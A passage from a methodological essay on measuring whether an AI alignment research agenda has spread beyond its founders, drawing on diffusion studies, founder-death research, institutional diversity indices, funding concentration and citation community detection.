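Applied to an agenda, the method tracks each author's first paper on the agenda instead of their first use of a macro. P1 is a source because nobody had published on the agenda before it. C then joined by writing P2 with a founder, and E by writing P5 with a founder. C brought in D through P4, D brought in F through P6, and E brought in G through P7. P8 is a second source because neither H nor I had published on the agenda before it. J joined through P9, which traces back to P8. P10 is a third source. Counting A and B, 7 of the 12 authors trace back to P1, 3 to P8 and 2 to P10.

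This graph supports the founder-dependence hypothesis less than the figure of 7 out of 12 suggests. Only two of the six arrivals after the three sources came through a founder. The other four came through C, D, E and H, which is more recruiters than we would expect under that hypothesis.

Rotabi and colleagues found that when an author received a macro and later passed it on, that author and the person who had shared it with them tended to write more papers together than similar pairs. There was no such difference when the new user didn't pass it on. This suggests some value in knowing whether new users recruit others, but the evidence is about how long collaborations last and applies to agendas only by analogy. The study also found that how fast a macro reached its first users predicted whether it would spread widely less well than the other features combined, including how experienced those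 users were and how closely they were connected. A burst of new authors in an agenda's first year may also be a weak guide to its future.

The rule for drawing arrows can change who counts as a separate start. Zhai and colleagues trace each adopter to the coauthor who adopted earliest, and they count coauthors from any paper in the collection, whatever its date. If H and A wrote a paper together in year 5, this rule would treat A as the person who brought H in, although H had begun two years earlier without A. The rule of Rotabi and colleagues would leave P8 as a source.

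Neither rule can show that two people had no contact, either before their first joint paper or at all. The physicist Richard Feynman invented Feynman diagrams and explained them to Freeman Dyson in person in 1948. Dyson then published two papers on them months before Feynman published any. An inheritance graph built from these publications would show two separate starting points, with Dyson's first.

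Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams for a very long calculation at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dyson was not a coauthor, but he had taught them the method and got them started, and they thanked him in print for "much helpful discussion". It is therefore worth reading the acknowledgements of every apparent source. If P10 acknowledges comments from A, it is no longer good evidence that West started alone. If it acknowledges nobody, the question stays open, since people forget to thank helpers and may not mention a talk they attended.

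### How much spread needs personal contact

Feynman diagrams are the best-documented case of an idea that hardly spread without personal teaching. They are line drawings that help physicists keep track of the terms in calculations about particles. Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* traces how 114 authors came to use them in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. Most had learned from Dyson or from someone he had taught. Young researchers who had worked with Dyson in Princeton, and the students and colleagues they trained in their next jobs, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman.

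Dyson's papers gave step-by-step instructions for using Feynman diagrams, but the papers alone were seldom enough to teach the method. One of the Princeton group had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change subject or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach it. Physicists in the Soviet Union did not use the diagrams widely until they could meet American colleagues again in the mid-1950s.

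Most of the papers in Kaiser's count would have been written without Feynman or Dyson, who can't have signed more than a small part of the output of 114 authors. A high share of founder-free papers is therefore compatible with an idea that spreads almost entirely from teacher to student. But the founders did not have to do the teaching. According to *The power of a good idea*, by Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, Feynman was working almost entirely on another subject by 1953, and Dyson changed direction the same year. New authors kept adopting the diagrams through 1954, when the American data end, and the diagrams later became a standard tool. An agenda can therefore continue without its founders even when every one of its authors can be traced back to them.

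Bettencourt and colleagues fitted models of epidemics to the number of authors who had used the diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The simplest model divides people into those who might adopt the idea, those who have adopted it and those who have dropped it. The best-fitting one adds a period of learning before adoption and a group of sceptics who draw people away. From each model they estimated the basic reproductive number, the average number of people one adopter would win over in a population new to the idea. In the simplest model this is

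*R*₀ = β/(γ + μ),

where β is the rate at which an adopter wins others over, γ is the rate at which adopters lose interest and μ is the rate at which they leave the field. An idea spreads if *R*₀ is above 1. In the best-fitting model the average estimates were about 15 for the United States, 25 for the Soviet Union and 65 for Japan. The values are high mainly because a physicist who learned the diagrams could go on teaching them for decades.

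These estimates deserve little weight. The American estimate was about 7 in the simplest model and 23 in one with a learning period but no sceptics, and all three models were fitted to only six years of data. In both models with a learning period, the best American fit put the rate of leaving at the lowest value allowed, which corresponds to working with the idea for 40 years. A different limit would probably have given a different *R*₀. An estimate for an alignment agenda with fifty papers would be even less reliable.

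The historical finding behind the models is firmer. Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in the three countries in which physicists learned the diagrams well enough from texts alone. However, Kaiser coauthored the paper and supplied the history, so the finding doesn't independently confirm his account.

Personal contact mattered less for the seven computer algorithms that Zhai and colleagues traced than for the diagrams, since direct adoption spread the algorithms about as much as coauthorship did. But adopters who came through a coauthor took less time to adopt and, among people who cited the algorithm more than once, cited it in a larger share of their later work. Researchers in distant fields such as history and art mostly appeared close to the start of the chains. This suggests that people who learn of an idea through a coauthor become more committed users, and that reading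 spreads it to places where its inventors know nobody. Part of the difference from the diagrams is due to method, since Zhai and colleagues would have classed Karplus and Kroll as adopting without a coauthor's help. But an algorithm with published code probably also needs less teaching than a new way to calculate.

Alignment agendas probably fall at different points between these cases. A team can test debate between language models using public models and a description of the procedure. An agenda built on unfamiliar mathematics may need something closer to the in-person contact of Dyson's shared office. Such an agenda would normally have few separate starting points even if its ideas were spreading well, so a fair comparison should match agendas on more than age.

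### When the central person is gone

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the closest thing to an experiment on losing a founder. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research.

For each scientist, the team took the papers from the last five years of life that listed that scientist as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. An algorithm then found related papers by comparing subject keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or coauthorship. The papers related to each starting paper formed one small subfield, for a total of 3,076. For comparison, the team selected 31,142 subfields around living scientists. The starting papers in the two groups came from the same journals and years and had similar numbers of authors and citations,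 and the scientists were of similar age.

They then compared the change in output after each death with the change in the comparison subfields over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that would have happened anyway, provided the two groups were on similar paths before the deaths, as they were. The team left out the dead scientists' own papers, which would have stopped in any case. They also accounted for the dependence between subfields around the same person, a problem that P8 and P9 pose on a smaller scale.

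A collaborator was anyone who had ever written a paper with the dead scientist on any subject. Collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish clearly from no change. The 8.6 percent rise could outweigh the 20.7 percent fall because non-collaborators had written about 89 percent of the papers to begin with.

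The fall in collaborators' output supports using distance 1 as a cutoff. Papers by a founder's direct coauthors are more likely to stop appearing once the founder is gone, so the two papers that account for the difference between 6 out of 10 and 4 out of 10 are weaker evidence of a self-sustaining agenda. They are still evidence, because collaborators produced nearly four-fifths of their expected output. The data do not show whether the same holds for people two links away.

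When an agenda loses its founder, non-collaborators may publish more in the subfield without continuing the agenda. Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of non-collaborators' papers citing nothing by the dead scientist rose by 16 percent, twice the rise among papers that did cite the scientist. Papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield rose by 14 percent, while those that cited some did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had not worked in the subfield before. They took up its main questions with ideas from outside it, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

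A subfield in this study is a topic, whereas an agenda is also a particular approach to a problem. If the founders of debate left and newcomers found other ways to supervise capable systems, research on supervision would grow even though nobody was pursuing debate. Someone who measured only the share of supervision papers without founders would wrongly conclude that the agenda had spread. The inclusion rule for the corpus therefore has to be narrow enough to separate work on the agenda from other work on the same problem.

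Azoulay and colleagues suggest that eminent scientists discourage outsiders merely by being in the field. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on grant review panels for the main American funder of medical research, and only three had been journal editors, so few could have blocked rivals directly. The increase in outsiders' papers was concentrated in subfields that had lost the most prominent people. It also seemed smaller where the remaining researchers often wrote together, though that difference could be due to chance. If alignment works the same way, a low share of outsiders could partly reflect a founder's reputation rather than a lack of interest in the problem.

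The results apply poorly to a founder who only changes topic, because that founder can still answer questions, review papers, recommend students and come back. Feynman's students, for example, kept using the diagrams under his supervision after he had turned to other work. Collaborators might therefore reduce their output by less than a fifth, and outsiders might feel less free to take over.

Founders also choose when to leave. The study relies on deaths because they usually have little to do with how a subfield is doing, and the increase in papers by non-collaborators appeared after both sudden and expected deaths. A founder may leave because the agenda has stalled, in which case the number of papers would have fallen anyway. If a founder leaves because others are already carrying the agenda forward, a later rise in papers could easily be mistaken for an effect of the departure.

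Some collaborators may follow the founder to a new topic. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) puts the chance that an existing collaborator joins a scientist's new topic at about 11 percent, and higher for those who had written more papers with the scientist. The people who know the agenda best are therefore the most likely to follow. Collaborators who don't follow the founder may also drop the agenda, and the 11 percent figure doesn't include them.

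The balance between collaborators and others matters more for a young agenda than for an established part of biology. Suppose the founders' coauthors write 60 percent of the agenda's papers that have no founder as an author. At the rates Azoulay and colleagues found, the agenda would lose about 12 percent of those papers through the coauthors and gain about 3 percent through everyone else. The rates may well differ for alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with other patterns of collaboration, and they leave open whether the results hold in industrial research, where much alignment work takes place.

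## Counting institutions, employers and funders

The number of institutions that publish on an agenda is a poor guide to its spread, because each institution counts the same however little it contributed. Suppose a founder's laboratory publishes 20 papers with two authors each, and three of them have a visiting second author, each from a different university. The count is four institutions, though the laboratory did nearly all the work.

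A better measure divides the credit for each paper and then allows for how unevenly institutions share the total.

### The effective number of institutions

Full counting gives an institution one credit for every paper with an author there. Fractional counting splits one credit per paper equally among its authors, and each author's share goes to their institution. In the ten-paper example, fractional counting gives Lab one credit for each of P1, P2 and P3 and half a credit for each of P4 and P5, for a total of 4. North and South get 1.5 each, East gets 2 and West gets 1. These add up to ten, the number of papers. Full credits would add up to twelve, because P4 and P5 would each count twice.

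*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions an argument that full and fractional counting measure different concepts, with full counting measuring participation. The visitors' universities did participate, so a full count of them is accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the agenda's work happens there. Fractional counting shows this better, but only roughly. As *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) points out, giving coauthors equal shares can badly misrepresent who did what on a single paper, and full counting also treats coauthors as equals.

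Another method divides a paper's credit equally among institutions instead of authors. If a paper has nine authors at Lab and one at North, North gets half the credit instead of a tenth. Dividing by author is safer for measuring spread, because a single outside coauthor then adds little to outside institutions' credit.

The effective number of institutions is the number of equally productive institutions that would give the same concentration of papers. If *p*ᵢ is institution *i*'s share of the credit, it is

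*N* = 1/Σ*p*ᵢ².

The shares in the example are 0.4, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.255, so the five institutions have an effective number of 3.9. The laboratory with three visitors has a raw count of four and an effective number of only 1.2.

The sum of squares is also the probability that two authors are at the same institution, if each is chosen by picking a paper at random and then one of its authors at random. Here that probability is 25.5 percent. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) uses the same sum to measure species diversity, and notes that economists call it the Herfindahl index and that political scientists use its reciprocal too.

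Ecologists use a family of such measures, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to the largest shares. As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, the Hill number of order 0 is the raw count and the one of order 2 is the formula above. The Hill number that gives the most weight to the largest share is 1 divided by that share, which is 2.5 in the example. Reporting the raw count of 5, the 3.9 and the 2.5 would show both that several institutions take part and that Lab dominates. *Geant4 Silver Anniversary* (2023) applied the Hill number of order 1 to citations of Geant4, a piece of physics software, and found that they came from a more diverse set of research areas than citations of two other programs or of the discovery of the Higgs boson.

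If only the six papers without a founder are counted, Lab's credit falls to 0.5 and South's to 1, while the others keep theirs. The effective number rises to 4.2 because excluding the founders' papers removes most of Lab's output. It falls to 2.7 if papers by the founders' direct coauthors are also excluded, and to 1.8 if papers by everyone connected to a founder are excluded. Part of this fall is due to the smaller number of papers, since three papers from one institution each can't have an effective number above 3. Comparisons between agendas should therefore use similar numbers of papers, if necessary by taking repeated random samples from the larger corpus.

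### Affiliations that mislead

When a founder changes employer, the number of institutions can rise even though nobody new has taken up the agenda. Suppose B had moved from Lab to a new institution, Coast, before writing P3 with C. Lab would lose half a credit to Coast, and the effective number would rise from 3.9 to 4.5, although the same twelve people had written the same ten papers. This matters for debate because Geoffrey Irving has changed employers since proposing it. Counting institutions only on founder-free papers removes the error, because B's move would leave that effective number at 4.2.

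The founder-free count doesn't correct for moves by other people in the founders' circle. If C had left Lab before writing P4, C's new employer would get half a credit for a founder-free paper. The remedy is to record where each author trained or first worked on the agenda, then recalculate the effective number using those places.

In the example, D and E learned the agenda at Lab. Crediting their share of the founder-free papers to Lab lowers the effective number from 4.2 to 3.8. F and G then learned it from D and E, and crediting their share to Lab as well lowers the number to 2.6. The total drop, from 4.2 to 2.6, measures how much of the institutional variety comes from Lab's visitors and the people they recruited.

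Fellowships can make a single project look like uptake at three institutions. Programmes such as MATS pair people new to alignment research with mentors employed elsewhere. The resulting paper may list the fellow's university, the mentor's employer, the programme or all three, although the university may have done nothing beyond enrolling the fellow. The founder-free rule excludes the paper if the mentor is a founder and a coauthor, but if the fellow only thanks the founder in the acknowledgements, the paper counts as founder-free work from the fellow's university. It helps to record the programme and the mentor separately from the listed affiliations.

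When an author lists several affiliations on the same paper, the usual solution is to divide that author's credit among them. If K had listed both West and Lab on P10, Lab would gain a quarter of a credit and the overall effective number would fall only from 3.9 to 3.7. It would matter far more that K worked partly at the founders' institution.

### A network of 363 institutions

The largest laboratories publish a lot of safety research but seem to share less of it with other institutions than universities do. Thieser and colleagues found this pattern in *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

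In one network of institutions, the leading universities had the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower on centrality. An agenda that starts at such a company could produce many papers while its effective number of institutions stays close to 1.

The result depends partly on how the network weights its links. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between the institutions has a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). For a ten-author paper, a five-five split gives a weight of about 3.3 and a nine-one split gives about 2.3, so a single author from the second institution creates a link about 70 percent as strong as an even split does.

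In the network of individuals, the link between two coauthors of a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). Thieser and colleagues call this Newman's weighting, but the formula in Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* is 1/(*n* − 1). Under Newman's formula, each author's links from one paper add up to 1, whatever the size of the team. With the square root, they add up to 1 on a two-author paper and 10 on a 101-author paper. Large teams are common in this collection, whose 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper.

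Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016) showed in *Constructing bibliometric networks* how much the weighting of links can matter. They mapped collaboration among 750 universities using 1.28 million papers from 2014. Only 0.05 percent of the papers involved more than 20 of the universities, but these papers produced 62 percent of all links when each link had a weight of one. They accounted for 4 percent under fractional weights equivalent to Newman's. With fractional weights, the universities separated into mostly national groups that had been hard to see before. Square-root weighting falls somewhere between these two methods.

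Thieser and colleagues attribute the field's cohesion to people who have worked in more than one place. Fewer than 10 percent of authors had several affiliations across the collection, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career rather than moved from graduate school to a first job in industry or at a nonprofit.

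Some of the association between changing affiliations and betweenness is built into the measure. An author with only one paper in the collection always has a betweenness of zero, because all of that author's coauthors are linked to one another. An author also needs at least two papers to have different affiliations on different papers. Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers are therefore more likely to score above zero, even if changing jobs has no effect. A better test would compare people who moved with people who wrote as many papers but didn't move.

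The choice of papers also matters. Thieser and colleagues wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they started with landmark papers, followed prominent researchers and checked the collection against four reading lists. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, objected in the comments that much safety research comes from fellowships that borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities seem so central. Kidd estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar programmes would bring the collection to 400 or 500 papers. Thieser's team agreed that the universities' centrality might be an artefact, since fellows may give their graduate programme as their affiliation, and said they would check how often this happens.

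Kidd has an obvious interest in seeing fellowships counted, but a larger dataset supports the general point. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026. It assigns each safety paper to a primary organisation that presumably led the work, and counts a fellowship programme as the host even if only the acknowledgements mention it. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every affiliation instead gives DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

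Neither ranking is simply correct. The compilers counted a company as the primary organisation only if its own authors led the paper, but they admit that they were laxer with other organisations, which raised Mila's total. It would be sensible to report both counts for an agenda, since the difference would indicate how much of the work a company's staff supervise or join without leading.

Measures based on other kinds of ties can also rank organisations differently. *A genealogy of AI safety* links organisations through events in the field's history, and Anthropic is the most connected of them.

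### When a new employee brings the idea

A new institution on the list may have taken up an idea because someone there read about it or because it hired someone who already worked on it. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Allison Morgan and colleagues measured how often ideas spread through hiring, using the hiring records of all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

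They had the publication records of 2,583 professors, with 200,476 papers in all, and chose five topics with distinctive vocabulary. Experts on each topic supplied keywords, which the team searched for in the titles before checking the results by hand. A department adopted a topic when one of its professors first published on it. The team attributed the adoption to hiring if three conditions held:

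- Nobody in the department had published on the topic before the new professor arrived.
- The new professor had published on it before arriving or within two years afterwards, which allows for delays in publishing earlier work.
- The new professor published on it again later.

Of the 241 adoptions the team found, 88 (37 percent) came through hiring. Some of these would have happened by chance, because professors take up new topics throughout their careers, including in the first years of a job. To estimate how many, the team kept the dates of everyone's papers but randomly shuffled the titles among them.

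| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modeling | 35% | 23% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |

Hiring clearly contributed to the spread of four of the topics, exceeding chance by 10 to 27 percentage points. Its contribution to the spread of deep learning did not differ significantly from chance. The team suggests that many departments took up deep learning without hiring anyone because it was so popular, though gaps in the data may also have hidden an effect.

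In 81 percent of the adoptions through hiring, the new professor came from a more prestigious university. This mostly reflects academic hiring in general, where only 9 to 14 percent of professors move to a department more prestigious than the one where they earned their doctorate.

For a young alignment agenda, the study is more useful for showing what to check than for predicting percentages. It covers university professors, while much alignment research happens at companies and nonprofits, where people may change jobs more often. But anyone can still look up whether the first person to publish on an agenda at each new institution had worked on it before arriving.

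The test misses people who learned the agenda as visitors. D learned it while visiting Lab, but D's first paper on the agenda already lists North as D's institution, so Morgan and colleagues' rule would attribute North's adoption to an existing employee. Records of visits and fellowships can help identify these cases.

### Institutions with the same funder

Five institutions that depend on one grantmaker could all stop work on an agenda after a single decision. They may still be independent in other ways, since a national research council can support rival departments for decades without making them agree, and researchers often choose a problem before they look for money. But when a funder is known to favour an agenda, applicants have a reason to propose work on it that they might not otherwise have chosen. Dan Hendrycks has made a complaint of this kind, that grantmakers helped to inflate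 interest in interpretability.

Someone can share a funder with the founders and still be outside their circle. A shared funder matters more if a founder advises it, because the founder can then influence who works on the agenda without appearing on any of the papers. Some people in alignment research combine such roles. Kidd, for example, runs a fellowship programme and distributes grants through the funding platform Manifund.

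The conference survey gives some idea of how concentrated funding is across the field. A language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 accepted papers and classified 2,328 as AI safety. The compilers then searched the full texts for a fixed list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of the papers had a confirmed connection.

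Five of the nine safety papers had such a connection in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The share fell from 56 to 16 percent, while the number of connected papers rose thirtyfold. Nine papers is a very small sample, but the Wilson interval for 2019 (27 to 81 percent) is well above the one for 2026 (14 to 18 percent). The compilers estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, which is too few to explain the fall.

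The 2026 figures include ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, and they count only the 954 of 999 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve. The total for the year will therefore be higher, and the share could change if NeurIPS papers have different backers.

Two other features of the survey may exaggerate how far safety research has spread beyond its dedicated organisations. Its definition of safety includes 457 papers on alignment training, some of which may be ordinary work on improving language models. Including such work lowers the connected share. The survey also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where dedicated organisations publish much of their work. It includes only nine conference papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on control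 from about a year.

A researcher with no connection to a listed organisation is also not necessarily independent of an agenda's founders. For example, a founder's former student who works at an unlisted university would count as unconnected. Most importantly, these figures describe the whole field, not any one agenda. An agenda could become more dependent on a single organisation while the field became less so.

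Among philanthropic funders, the survey found Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) far ahead, with acknowledgements in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. But those 120 were only about 5 percent of the safety papers. Open Philanthropy may dominate philanthropic support for safety research and still have funded a small part of the research at these conferences, much of which comes from companies and universities with their own money.

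Acknowledgements probably understate Coefficient Giving's role, because a grant can pass through another organisation first. For example, the *Shallow review* notes that Coefficient Giving supports research on strange behaviour in language models through Truthful AI, and a paper's acknowledgements might name only Truthful AI. The review, which Coefficient Giving also funded, lists it as a supporter of at least 25 agendas, but uses its old name in some entries and its new one in others, so automatic name matching would count two funders. The entries are also brief, because the compilers spent only about two hours on each. The entry for debate, for instance, lists the funders as "Google, others".

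The effective number of institutions ignores all of this. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers treat every kind as completely different from every other, although ecologists expect diversity to fall when the kinds become more alike. A more general formula allows for similarity:

*N* = 1/Σ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of institutions and *z*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between institutions *i* and *j*, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity. Each institution has a similarity of 1 with itself. If *z* is 0 for every other pair, the result is the ordinary effective number.

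Suppose Lab, North and South all depend on one grantmaker. If sharing a funder counts as a similarity *z* of 0.5, the effective number falls from 3.9 to 2.5. If it counts as 1, which treats the three as a single institution, the number is 1.9. Nobody knows the right value of *z*, so it is best to report the result at both 0 and 1. An agenda that scores well at both has several institutions and several funders.

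A cruder check is to delete every paper that the largest funder supported. In the example, that leaves the three papers from East and West. This check understates the agenda's spread if other funders would have replaced the money. The timing of grants gives better evidence. If East published on the agenda before its first grant for it, or kept publishing after a grant ended, the funder is less likely to be the reason for East's interest.

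## Communities in the coauthorship and citation networks

Several institutions with separate funders can work on the same agenda without using one another's results. Each group may cite the founding paper but no work by other outsiders. The agenda then has readers in many places, but if one group stopped working on it, the others might not notice. A citation community is a group of papers with denser citation links to each other than to the rest of the network. To find out whether outsiders have formed one, we need to look at which papers they cite.

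### Three kinds of citation link

A direct citation links a paper to another in its reference list. Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both. Bibliographic coupling links two papers when their reference lists share at least one entry.

Bibliographic coupling can be measured as soon as a paper appears, while co-citation depends on later papers citing it alongside others, which can take years. Direct citation is the most relevant to an agenda's spread, because an outsider who builds on another outsider's result will normally cite it.

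Coupling can make papers look like a close community when they share only one reference. In the ten-paper example, P2 to P10 all cite P1, so all 36 pairs among these nine papers are coupled, but no two of them share any other reference. Anyone who uses this measure on an agenda should therefore exclude the founding paper first. Co-citation gives a more accurate picture here. It links P1 to P4, P5 and P8, and no paper cites two outsiders' papers together.

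### A star around the founding paper

The six founder-free papers make nine citations. Six go to P1, one goes to P5, which has a founder among its authors, and two go to other founder-free papers (P6 cites P4, and P9 cites P8). The three citations to papers other than P1 are all self-citations, meaning that the citing and cited papers share an author. D wrote both P4 and P6, E wrote both P5 and P7, and H wrote both P8 and P9. Without the self-citations, the pattern is a star around P1, the founding paper, although 60 percent of the papers have no founder as an author.

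*A multi-dimensional framework for characterizing the citation impact of scientific publications* (Bu, Waltman and Huang, 2019) proposes a measure of this pattern. It calls a paper's impact deep if the papers that cite it also cite one another, and broad if they don't. Three of the nine papers that cite P1 (33 percent) also cite another of the nine. The median share was 72 percent among about 550,000 papers with at least 100 citations each, and 66 percent in mathematics and computer science. Without self-citations, P1's share would be zero.

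The comparison is rough, because nine papers have few others to cite, and Bu and colleagues consider the percentage meaningful only for papers with many citations. They also don't regard deep impact as better than broad impact. A statistical tool can have broad impact because it is useful in many fields whose researchers have no reason to cite one another. But a paper comparing bibliographic databases had a very broad impact too, presumably because people cited it to justify their choice of database without engaging with it further.

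The lack of citations between outsiders is also weak evidence in such a small corpus, because early outsiders have few other outsiders to cite. Suppose each of the six founder-free papers had cited one paper by other people, chosen at random from those of earlier years. On average, 1.4 of the six citations would have gone to founder-free papers, but about 17 percent of the time none would have.

A self-sustaining community would look different even with the same authors and papers. Suppose P7 also cited P4, P9 also cited P6, and P10 also cited both P6 and P8. The founder-free papers would then contain ten citations to other people's work, four of them to founder-free papers. P10 would co-cite P6 and P8, which would suggest that someone at West saw the work at North and East as parts of one subject.

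In time, some papers would cite outsiders' results without citing the founding paper. Bu and colleagues also measure this, as the share of a paper's citing papers that cite none of its references. For P4 and P8 that share is zero, because P6 and P9 also cite P1. A high share for an outsider's paper would suggest that people use it as a starting point in its own right.

### Modularity and the Leiden algorithm

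Nobody can trace every citation by hand in a network of thousands of papers, so researchers use algorithms to find communities. Many of these algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, a score for how much denser the links within communities are than chance would produce. With an adjustable setting γ, the formula is

*Q* = Σ[*l*ₛ/*L* − γ(*d*ₛ/2*L*)²],

where the sum runs over all communities, *L* is the number of links in the network, *l*ₛ is the number of links inside community *s*, and *d*ₛ is the total number of link ends attached to its papers. The first term is the fraction of all links that fall inside the community. With γ equal to 1, the second is the fraction we would expect there if every paper kept its number of links but had its partners chosen at random. Treating the whole network as one community gives a score of zero.

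Trying every possible division would take far too long, so algorithms search for a good one. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced the Leiden algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Put each paper in a community of its own. Take the papers in random order and move each one to the community that raises the score most, if any does. When a paper moves, check its neighbours again.
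2. Within each resulting community, start again from single papers and merge those that are well connected. The choice of merger is partly random, with larger improvements more likely. A community may split into several parts at this step.
3. Treat each part as a single node and repeat the process until the score stops rising.

The second step corrects a fault in the older Louvain algorithm. When Louvain moves a paper to another community, the papers left behind can stay grouped together even if that paper was the only link between two halves of the group. Traag and colleagues found that up to 16 percent of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25 percent were badly connected. The Leiden algorithm guarantees connected communities, but it can't correct the faults of modularity.

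### Where community-finding fails

The most important of these faults for a young agenda is that modularity can hide small communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are obvious, but merging them into 15 pairs raises modularity from 0.876 to 0.888.

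More generally, two equal communities joined by one link can merge if each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. In a network of 50,000 citations, that threshold is about 158. An agenda of fifty papers that each cite three of the others has only 150 internal links, so it could be merged with a neighbouring topic of similar size even if only one citation connected them.

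Raising γ produces more and smaller communities but doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that often no value of γ recovers the communities built into realistic test networks. Traag and colleagues also describe an alternative score in which γ is a density threshold, so links within a community must be denser than γ and links between communities must be sparser. This avoids the resolution limit, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

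The results can also be unstable. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) found that a network typically has an enormous number of divisions with nearly the same high score, and that these can differ in which nodes they place in the largest communities. Even the ten-paper example has four equally good divisions when γ is 1. In one, P1, P2, P3 and P10 form a community, and the pairs P4 and P6, P5 and P7, and P8 and P9 form three more. Moving any one of these pairs into P1's community leaves the score unchanged at 0.167. The citations give no reason to prefer one division over the others, so it would be arbitrary to say which outsiders belong with the founders.

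A high score does not prove that the communities are real either. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that networks with links placed at random can score highly, because a network can be divided in so many ways that some will fit by luck. The usual remedy is to compare the network with a null model, a randomised version of it. One rewires the links many times, finds the best score each time, and checks whether the real network's score is clearly higher. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that even this test has errors in both directions, and that some networks pass although most people would see no communities in them.

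In a very small corpus the test may be useless. P1 has nine links, so in any rewiring it must still link to all nine other papers. The six papers with a second link must then pair up. There are 15 ways to pair them, and all of them score 0.167, the same as the original.

Modularity also doesn't distinguish a star from a close community when it is computed on the agenda alone. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) notes that the highest possible score is zero both for a star and for a network in which everything links to everything else, since neither has any worthwhile division. To find out whether an agenda's papers belong together, one has to include papers on neighbouring topics, as CSET did when it mapped whole fields. For a corpus of fifty papers, counting the citations between outsiders directly is simpler and more reliable. If a larger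 corpus needs an algorithm, it is best to run it many times at several values of γ and report how often two outsiders' papers fall in the same community.

### Two camps in AI safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used null models and removal tests to study how separate research on AI safety is from research on AI ethics, which concerns matters such as fairness and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the ones whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442 papers.

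Each paper's label came from its keywords. Only safety keywords appeared in 2,874 papers, only ethics keywords in 2,959, and both in 609. Each author's label came from the keywords in all their papers combined.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp or the other. This is a measure of homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind. In a second network, with papers as nodes and shared authors as links, the figure was 71.2 percent.

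They compared these results with two null models. The first keeps every link but shuffles the camp labels among authors, to show how much homophily would arise if camp had no bearing on coauthorship. The second keeps each author's number of links but changes the partners. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

The labels could still have inflated the result, because they come from the same papers that create the links. Under the published definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers. They can't have coauthored a paper with a pure ethics author, because that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100 percent by definition.

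The published figure must come from a looser rule. The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to exactly 83.1 percent if every link in the calculation joins authors from just two categories. But 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed, so perhaps each of them was counted in the camp that most of their keywords came from.

Some inflation would remain under that rule. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author belongs to the camp of most of their papers. Two authors with three papers each would have the same label 62.5 percent of the time if they wrote one paper together, and 75 percent of the time if they wrote two together. Shuffling labels among authors doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between coauthors' labels. It would be better to shuffle the papers' labels and then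 recalculate the authors' labels, or to label each author using only papers not shared with the coauthor in question.

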